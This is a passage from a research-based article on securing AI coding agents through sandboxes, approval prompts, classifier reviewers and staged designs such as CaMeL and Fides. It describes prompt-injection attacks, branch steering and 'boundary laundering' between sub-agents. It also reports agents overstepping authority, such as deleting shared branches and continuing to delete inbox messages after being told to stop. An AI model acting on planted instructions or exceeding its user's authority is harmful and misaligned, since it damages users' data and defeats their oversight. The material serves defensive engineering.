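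The standard makes the instructions portable, but Griffiths (2026) notes in *Build once, run on any agent*, a guide for GitHub users, that tools and permissions remain specific to the host. Permissions differ even among Anthropic's own products. A skill used through the Claude API runs in a container that has no network access and cannot install new packages. In Claude Code, the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. In the claude.ai app, network access depends on the settings.

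The README skill would therefore fail on the API when it tried to test the installation commands, and would succeed in Claude Code with far more access than the test needs. Supporters consider this a sensible division of work, in which the skill's author supplies a procedure and whoever runs the computer sets its limits. But that person has to work out what the procedure needs, because the author may not have written it down.

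### Combining skills, programs and tool servers

Few developers use only skills, only command-line programs or only MCP servers. If the library's documentation requires a company login, for example, a skill could give the order of the steps, command-line programs could read the code and run the tests, and an MCP server could fetch the private pages. The server is useful because it keeps the password out of the computer where the agent runs commands.

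Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) presents skills as a way to supply the expertise that agents still lacked for real work after MCP had become the standard way to connect them to outside systems. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats MCP and skills as separate layers of one system, with MCP providing access and skills providing procedure.

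An MCP server can now supply skills as well as tools, through an extension that the Model Context Protocol project finalized on September 13, 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the idea as shipping "the manual with the product". The server offers the skill's files as resources, MCP's term for read-only content, so the core protocol needed no new type of object. Microsoft's *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) describes software that loads skills this way. A central team publishes a skill once, and agents across the company load it when they need it. Any change to the central copy, whether a correction or a mistake, can reach all of them without a new release.

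### Code that calls tools

Developers can also keep typed tools but have the model write code that calls them, instead of requesting one call at a time. For example, a user might ask an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it out in full as an input to the second. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published on November 4, 2025, estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A short program can pass the transcript from one tool to the other without the model processing it.

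Varda and Pai had described the same technique on September 26, under the name Code Mode. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software collects the tool definitions from each MCP server and converts them into functions in TypeScript, a common programming language.
2. The model receives these function definitions and a single tool, which executes code.
3. The model writes a program that calls the functions it needs, with loops and conditions where they help.
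4. The program runs in a sandbox with no internet access. Each function call goes back to the agent loop, which adds the credentials and forwards the call to the right server.
5. The model receives only what the program prints.

In this first version, the model still received every function definition at the start, so the savings came from results no longer passing through the model. Anthropic's version also reduces the number of definitions the model reads. It stores each tool as a file in a folder for its server, and the model lists the folders and opens only the files it needs. Anthropic reports that this cut token use in its example from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7%. It says this saves time and cost too, but those may not fall by the same proportion, because the model has to write a program and the program takes time to run.

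AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* reports a smaller saving from a small test by an analyst firm. The test used an older model, GPT-4.1, with a web-browsing server. Code execution cut input tokens by 78.5%, from 771,000 to 165,000. It used 2.2 times as many output tokens, which usually cost more, and the firm estimated that the total cost fell by about 70%. Both methods completed all of the test queries.

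The largest published saving in tokens, 99.9%, is reported by Carey in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title. Cloudflare's programming interface has more than 2,500 operations, but its new MCP server offers only two tools. `search` runs the model's code against a description of all the operations, and `execute` runs code that calls them. The two tools' definitions take up about 1,000 tokens, while a server with a separate tool for every operation would need 1.17 million. But nobody could have used that larger server, because 1.17 million tokens was more than the most advanced models could take in. A fairer comparison might be with a handful of smaller servers, which Cloudflare offered before. In Carey's example, an agent protecting a website from a flood of malicious traffic needed four tool calls to find the right operations and read the current settings.

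Code can reduce a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows to the five that matter before the model receives any of it. Anthropic suggests the client could also replace email addresses and phone numbers with stand-ins, so the real contact details move between two systems without reaching the model. An agent can also save a program that worked, add a `SKILL.md` file, and use it later as a skill.

Cloudflare now turns the technique on by default for gateways that combine several MCP servers, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026). Anthropic warns that running the model's code safely takes extra work to provide a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes a design in which the server runs the code and takes on that work, so the user's agent needs no sandbox of its own.

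Code Mode lets a model combine steps freely, as a shell does, but doesn't give it a general-purpose computer. The sandbox in Carey's version has no file system, and code running there can affect the outside world only through the functions it is given. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic, because a supervisor may struggle to tell which requests an operation legitimately needs, and the model may have to guess which ones the filter will block. Each function includes its own authorization, much like a capability in the older sense of a ticket. Carey argues that a shell has a much broader attack surface. But the documentation agent could not test its installation instructions in such a sandbox, because it could not install a package and run it there.

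With the code on the server, an outside gateway that reads only tool names also couldn't distinguish a request that lists settings from one that deletes them, because both would call `execute`. Cloudflare instead limits the damage through the agent's access token, which the server narrows to the permissions users choose to grant when they connect.

### OpenAI's hosted shell and container

OpenAI offers a shell through its Responses API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach its models. The API runs the agent loop in OpenAI's service and forwards the model's shell commands to a container, which can execute several at once in separate sessions. The model sets a limit on each command's output, and if the output exceeds it, the API keeps the beginning and the end and marks where it removed text.

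Developers upload skills as versioned folders, each with an ID. Before the model receives the prompt, the API unpacks the skill's folder in the container and adds the skill's name, description and location to the context. The model then opens the instructions with ordinary shell commands. The container may contact only the outside addresses on an allowlist, and developers can tie credentials to particular addresses. Xu and colleagues don't describe a list of permitted commands.

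The container isolates the files and programs that the commands can use. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program that applies the allowlist and lets the traffic be observed. The container holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the proxy substitutes the real ones when a request goes to an approved address. A script that prints every setting in the container would reveal no usable key. The script could still send requests to an approved address, and the proxy would add the real key, so the key's permissions matter as much as its secrecy.

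Files and databases persist in the container between commands. Xu and colleagues recommend putting large inputs there instead of pasting them into the prompt, for example as a database that the model can query for a few rows. When the conversation approaches the context limit, the API replaces older parts with a shorter, encrypted record of the important details, which is called compaction. A long-running agent may therefore lose the exact wording of a file it read earlier, but it can read the file again.

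### Google's managed agents

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a similar service, in which each agent works in a Linux sandbox with a shell tool and a file tool. The developer writes a configuration that lists the permitted internet domains, any MCP servers, the folders to attach from Google's storage service, and the skills to include from Google's Skill Registry. The developer also specifies the folder where the agent will find each skill. For example, a PDF skill and a finance skill might both go into `/.agent/skills/`.

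The platform turns this configuration, unlike a skill's header, into permissions. The sandbox receives access tokens that work only for the listed folders and skills, and holds no general credentials for the rest of the developer's project. The platform sends an MCP server's credentials only to that server's address. Network access is off until the developer lists domains, and even then the sandbox can reach only public internet locations by default.

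A sandbox lasts for seven days after its last interaction, but the agent's configuration remains until someone deletes it. Packages the agent installs stay in the saved environment for later work. Several agents can share one environment, including its files and packages, by giving the same ID.

This persistence saves the documentation agent time, because it doesn't have to install the same test software every day. But a package installed during Monday's test is still there on Friday, when a different agent may be using the environment for a different job. A developer who wants each job to start clean has to give each one a new environment.

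### Why the sandbox sets the limit

Critics object that a shell reverses deny by default. A typed server might offer only three operations, whereas a shell offers every program on the machine, and anyone who wants to exclude some of them has to think of each one.

Supporters reply that limits should apply to files, network addresses and credentials rather than to a list of commands. The Agent Skills specification has an example that pre-approves every command beginning with `git`, a program that tracks changes to code. But a program's name often doesn't show what a particular command will do. An agent allowed to run Python, for instance, can write a program to read any file or contact any address that the process can reach. Limits on access apply equally to Python, `git` and programs that nobody anticipated.

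Google's sandbox, for example, includes commands that use outside resources but denies access to those resources by default. It comes with `curl` and `wget`, which download from the internet, and `gcloud`, which manages Google's cloud services. An agent can run all three, but with the network off, none of them can connect to anything. Even if `gcloud` could connect, it would have no general credentials to use.

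This answers the objection only where such a sandbox exists. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code now offers file and network isolation, but the user has to turn it on. Otherwise, a skill's scripts have the same network access as the user's other programs. On an ordinary laptop without isolation, the shell gives the agent all the user's permissions, as the critics fear.

A single boundary also gives each step the combined permissions of all the steps. While the documentation agent tests its installation instructions, code from strangers runs on the same computer as the private repository and can reach the documentation site and the package site. AgentBox avoids this combination because its file server has no network access and its fetch server has no files. A developer who prefers the shell could run the installation test in a second sandbox without the private code, but would then have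 to maintain two sets of rules and find a way to move results between the sandboxes.

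## The case for approving actions as they happen

A third group of developers would let the documentation agent work on the user's own computer and check its risky actions one at a time. Suppose the library needs a database that already runs on that computer, and the README should explain how to connect to it. With the user's own access, the agent can test those instructions immediately, whereas in a disposable sandbox someone would first have to copy the database in or open a connection to it.

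Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. It first put local MCP servers inside the virtual machine but later moved them out, partly because some had to work with databases and other processes on the host, according to *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026).

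The other argument is that permissions don't capture what the user wants. An agent may have permission to delete branches (parallel versions of a project's code) that the user wants to keep. In an example adapted from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. The same commands might have been right in other circumstances, so someone has to compare each action with the request that led to it.

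### Rules, prompts, reviewers and interruptions

Claude Code lets users write rules that allow, ask about or deny particular tools, commands, file paths, web domains and MCP servers (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The documentation agent's user might allow it to read files in the repository, require it to ask before installing packages, and deny any command that publishes code. Such rules save time but tend to become too broad, for example by allowing every command that begins with `python`. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026, and that rules this broad were common.

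Under an "ask" rule, the agent shows the user a command and waits for approval. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. The user decides, but may not be able to tell from the command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

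A second model can take the user's place. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, handles a requested action as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do those that the user's narrower rules allow. Auto mode sets aside broad rules like the one for Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can review them through version control.
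3. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans toward blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model assesses the action again, this time with written reasoning.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

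The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

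Users can also watch the agent without approving each step and interrupt when it goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% reported doing this. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Interruption may be better suited to correcting a long task than to stopping one harmful command. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

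### OpenHands makes isolation optional

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, first made isolation mandatory, then dropped the requirement. Their first version, V0, ran every tool call in a Docker container. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with this design. The agent and its sandbox were separate processes, so one could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted the session. On shared servers, one user's heavy job could crash other people's agents. To let tools run directly on a user's machine, the developers had to write second versions of existing code. They also found V0 a poor fit for MCP, which in their view assumes that agents have direct access to local credentials, files and code editors.

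In OpenHands V1, the agent and its tools run in a single process by default, and a developer can put both in a container when a job needs it. OpenHands' principle is that "Sandboxing should be opt-in, not universal." The company ran V0 and V1 side by side for 15 days, and its own software caused 78 failures per thousand conversations in V0 and 30 in V1. This is better evidence for keeping the agent and its tools together than for running them without isolation, because the failures that disappeared came from network communication between the agent and the sandbox, which V1 avoids even inside a container.

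Approval matters more when an agent runs without a container. OpenHands can rate each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a separate policy determines whether it asks the user about every action, none, or only risky ones. With the default analyzer, the model that proposes an action also rates it. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges that a model can be manipulated, and OpenHands also offers analyzers with fixed rules that flag patterns such as downloading a script and immediately running it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenHands uses the highest rating when analyzers disagree and treats an analyzer failure as a high-risk rating. Developers have to set up both the analyzer and the policy, because adding an analyzer doesn't by itself produce approval prompts.

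### What the approval figures show

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It links this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate alone isn't evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Measuring inattention requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

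By August the approval rate was 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Users do push back, then, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to run the tests. For a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even early in a session. Developers may also be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose.

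Independent surveys suggest that attention varies with the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% reported reading them carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people may check the most consequential requests closely even if they approve most requests overall. Wu and colleagues found that careful code review doesn't necessarily carry over to actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

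According to Anthropic's May data, experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones but interrupt the agent more. This fits a shift from checking each step to supervising the whole task. The data don't show that the interruptions came in time or that experience caused the change. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting settings to their preferences.

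Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* also reports that an operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. Commands that stay inside the sandbox's limits run without a prompt, and the user decides only about exceptions. The figure doesn't measure harm prevented, but fewer prompts could improve safety if users gave the remaining ones more attention. Similarly, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue, without human subjects, to conclude that requiring approval for every action can be less safe than requiring it less often.

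### How well a second model judges

Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocked about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. That figure is based on 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 91%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent.

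Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer, which approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Neither that rate nor the 93% for human users shows how many of the approvals were right.

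An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files. The agents' automated reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. The rates at which they blocked permitted and forbidden actions did not differ significantly.

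The main cause was missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying that only the user's own files may go. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that made them forbidden appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

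| Agent | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so the improved figures are a best case. They are still compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues tested ordinary-looking ones that were wrong only because of an unstated limit. The second kind is closer to the unwanted deletions that motivate approval, and reviewers judge such commands poorly without the relevant facts. When the agents themselves received these sentences at the start and repeated the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions in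 384 runs, so there were none for the reviewers to catch.

### Why approval doesn't replace isolation

Supporters of isolation reply that isolation and approval serve different purposes. Isolation limits what an action can reach, even if someone approves it by mistake. Approval checks whether the user wants an action that those limits permit, or an exception to them. A sandbox could keep the documentation agent away from the user's private keys, but it couldn't stop the agent from ruining the README. Codex combines the two. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the automated reviewer replaces the person who decides on requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, while the sandbox keeps the same file and network limits.

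Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as a layer of defense inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A reviewer that relies on the user's request also cannot help much if an attacker has tricked the user into making that request.

How well approval prompts work also depends on who reads them. Anthropic considers them workable in Claude Code only because its average user is a developer who can read shell commands. It says other users shouldn't have to judge a command like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and all its subfolders. An office worker who can't interpret this can only guess or trust the agent. Anthropic therefore gave Claude Cowork a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user's answer.

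Plain-language prompts help only partly. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in everyday words. Participants who decided on each action blocked 59.6% of the seven, and those who decided only on the actions a model referred to them blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules first and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant could reasonably want a $25 airport lounge pass. But even among those who decided on every action, about a third let the assistant read their private messages, which the task did not require.

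## The case for splitting a task into stages with different permissions

Even with permission lists, sandboxes and approval prompts, the documentation agent can still have both the private code and a stranger's web page in one context. AgentBox's separate file and fetch servers don't prevent this, because one model reads the results of both. A fourth group of developers would split the task into stages so that no single stage has everything an attacker needs.

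In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) build their argument on Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Data theft fails at any stage that lacks one of these, even if the model follows a planted instruction exactly. They point out that a single sandbox around one process can't separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. They would instead deny network access to the stage that reads untrusted content, and keep that content away from the stage that has network access.

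Training reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to the model's responses. An attacker who can edit a public web page may get many attempts.

A malicious instruction can also cause harm without stealing data. For example, an instruction to delete files needs neither private data nor a network. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues therefore propose a broader rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025): once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current types of language model, so they describe six patterns for agents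 with narrower jobs.

### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, because the model writes the body after reading the calendar.

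The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, also keeps the planning model away from the text:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools. It never receives untrusted text.
2. When someone's email or web page needs processing, the privileged model calls a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools.
3. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR` and gives the privileged model only the name.
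4. The privileged model can use the name in a later tool call, and the program substitutes the real value as it makes the call.

A quarantined model can also return a structured fact that the next stage may read. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, and a later step emails the files marked yes. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done that by writing a real invoice, and the file can't affect how the agent treats any other file. The restricted format provides the protection, because a yes or a number has no room for the instructions that a free-text summary could carry.

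### Permissions attached to data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the dual LLM pattern further. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. For the documentation agent, a simplified version might be:

```
page  = fetch("docs.example.org/install")
facts = quarantined_model("Extract the install steps", page)
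code  = read_files("repo/")
text  = quarantined_model("Write a README", code, facts)
write_file("README.md", text)
```

An interpreter, the program that executes this code line by line, records where each value came from and who may receive it. `text` derives partly from `code`, so it inherits the limits on the private code. A security policy could allow writing it to `README.md` but block any call that would send it to a website. In CaMeL, the fixed program prevents untrusted text from adding steps, and the permissions on each value limit where the existing steps can send data.

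Most published tests use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and Slack accounts where testers plant instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Performance fell more on longer professional tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates industrial maintenance work to four specialists. Using CaMeL in every agent cut task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the program was complete before any data arrived. Some tasks turned out to need an extra call. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested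 dates and returned data from a nearby period, and the main agent's program continued with the wrong data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one step at a time. Fides attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. If either source is untrusted, so is the result.

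Before each tool call, Fides can apply two rules. A call with consequences must come from a context that contains only trusted data, and information may go only to people permitted to read it. A single web page would normally make the whole context untrusted, so Fides stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can then ask a quarantined model a limited question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy can let the yes-or-no answer into the context, on the reasoning that an attacker can do little with one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into another variable, which Fides passes to the calendar tool without showing the planner its contents.

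Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Task group | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with the rules enforced | Fides with the rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against it or Fides once the rules were enforced. The paper's headline figure, that Fides completes 8% more tasks, compares it with the basic agent under the same rules. Averaged over the four groups, Fides completed about 50% of the tasks and the unprotected basic agent about 84%. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and raised Fides's lead under the rules to 16 points. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent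 to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

The count of zero attacks also depends on the definition of an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against Fides, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection. Their criteria exclude attacks that alter a text without changing the agent's steps or revealing confidential data. The researchers also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of the version they tested, so the table doesn't measure how much those would help.

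CaMeL and Fides can both miss information that leaks through a choice. Suppose a program sets a value to "urgent" only if an untrusted page contains a certain word. The value came from the program, but the page determined whether the program set it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can leave such a value marked as trusted. With Fides, someone who can observe the order of tool calls may be able to infer something about the data behind them.

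### Permissions that shrink along a chain of tools

An agent can also leak data without breaking any single tool's rules. It may have permission to read a salary spreadsheet, summarize text and send email, but it must not email a summary of the salaries. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) found that checks on individual calls stop unauthorized writes but can't recognize sensitive content in an ordinary message to an authorized destination.

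Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, address this with a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Each value has a budget, the set of places it may still go. When tool *t* produces a result *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the result's budget is

*B*(*y*) = *Pass*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where *Pass*(*t*) is the most that the tool's manifest allows for its output, and ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common. If the program may only display the salaries but may display or send some public news, it may only display a summary of both. Each step can shrink a budget but never enlarge it, so rewording or combining data can't restore a permission that the source lacked.

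Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. These results relied on carefully written manifests. In a separate comparison, expert manifests blocked every attack, manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9%, and naive ones blocked 27.3%. With the naive manifests, the agent also completed only half of the harmless tasks.

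The proxy can't determine which parts of a long context influenced the model's next request, so it applies the strictest budget of anything the model has read to everything the model then writes. After reading private code, the documentation agent might be unable to request another web page, because the request itself is a message to the outside. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult harmless scenarios, and 20% when it reset the budget between tasks. Liu likewise found that budgets covering a whole session stopped leaks only by refusing unrelated work too.

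Most of the attacks that succeeded against ChainCaps used scripts that the agent wrote to run later, passed data between shell commands, or relied on indirect injection. A proxy that reads MCP messages cannot monitor what happens inside a shell.

### Stages that the operating system keeps apart

Sandlock, a sandbox for Linux, separates the processes instead of tracking the data. Its pipeline operator passes each program's output to the next, like `|` in a shell, but each program has its own limits on which files and network addresses it can access. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage has access to a folder of private data and prints one file from it. The second stage converts that text to capital letters and has no access to the folder. An attacker who took over the second stage would get nothing from the folder except what came through the pipe.

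The dual LLM pattern and CaMeL describe how to divide the work but not how to keep each part to its role. Sandlock's restrictions apply to any program a stage runs, including a script the model has just written, because the kernel enforces the fixed rules and a small supervising process handles those that depend on run-time details. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes through the pipe between stages, so a compromised stage can still send misleading text to the next one. They also note that it enforces whatever division the developer specifies, without checking that the division makes sense.

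### The documentation agent in stages

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies is a coding assistant that reads online documentation, installs packages and publishes code. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strict description of the library's functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The coding agent receives only this description. Applied to the documentation agent, with a separate stage for testing the installation, the pattern might be:

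| Stage | What it has | What it lacks | What an instruction planted on the website could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The user's request | Web text, private code | Nothing, because the plan is complete before any page arrives |
| Fetch | An ordinary program that downloads the planned pages | Private code, a model | Nothing, because no model reads the page here |
| Extract | The page and a quarantined model | Private code, network, tools | Put false facts in the form, such as the wrong package name, but not open a file or contact anyone |
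| Test | The install command, a disposable computer, access to the package site | Private code, credentials | Get a malicious package to run and report success, but not reach the repository |
| Write | The private code, the completed form, the test result, write access to `README.md` | Network, the original page | Put a wrong command in the README, but not send the code out or change another file |

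The test stage is the most exposed to hostile code because it runs whatever the website recommended. It needs no private data, so the developer can give it a fresh computer and delete it afterwards. The writing stage has access to the code but not the network. If it receives only a short form, a planted instruction would have to fit into a field such as a function name and still get the model to follow it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this unlikely if the form is strict enough.

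If an instruction did get through the form and made the model copy a password into the README, the password would leak when someone published the file. Removing network access from a stage keeps it from sending data out while it runs, but its output can still carry data out later.

The design also makes the README harder to write. The writing model receives function names and input types but none of the library's explanations or example code, which are often the most useful part of documentation. A developer could add a free-text field for them, but then free text from the library could reach the writing model, which the form was meant to prevent.

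### False facts across a clean boundary

Splitting a task can prevent an attacker from choosing the agent's actions but still let them control the information it uses. In the calendar example, the agent emails the right person the wrong schedule. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which Fides then delivers through an authorized call. They could require the contents to be trusted as well as the destination, but then the agent could no longer send summaries of outside email.

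For the documentation agent, the worst false fact is probably the name of a malicious package. The form accepts it because it looks like any other name. The agent's test harms only the disposable computer, but people who follow the README will install the package on their own machines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of a similar case in which an agent adds a malicious package to the code as a dependency, and the user later downloads the package to make the program work.

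False facts can also affect which steps the agent takes if the plan contains choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program that anticipates many situations, with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. A quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the program picks the matching branch. An attacker who disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice can get the program to click on it, because closing cookie notices was already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A plan that covers more situations gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

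Limits on data can narrow this gap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that fixes in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four published benchmarks. A false fact that leads only to permitted requests would still get through.

### Trust between sub-agents

Sub-agents, which handle parts of a task for a main agent, are a natural way to build stages. Anthropic notes that they can isolate untrusted content and return structured facts to the main agent. It also warns that developers may trust a sub-agent's output more than a raw web page because it came from "us", and that an attacker can exploit this extra trust.

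Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every agent uses CaMeL correctly. Suppose a main agent gets installation steps from a web-reading agent and passes them to a README-writing agent. The main agent's planning model never receives the steps, but its program inserts them into a request such as "Write a README with these steps: …". The writing agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its own privileged model receives the web text as a trusted instruction. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source is vulnerable to it if agents can freely pass results along in requests, however secure each agent is by itself.

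The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each sub-agent two inputs. One is a message, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The other is a set of variables that the sub-agent's program can use but its planning model can't read. For example, the writing agent would receive the message "Write a README with the steps provided" and a variable containing the steps. Labels stay attached to the variables as they move between agents.

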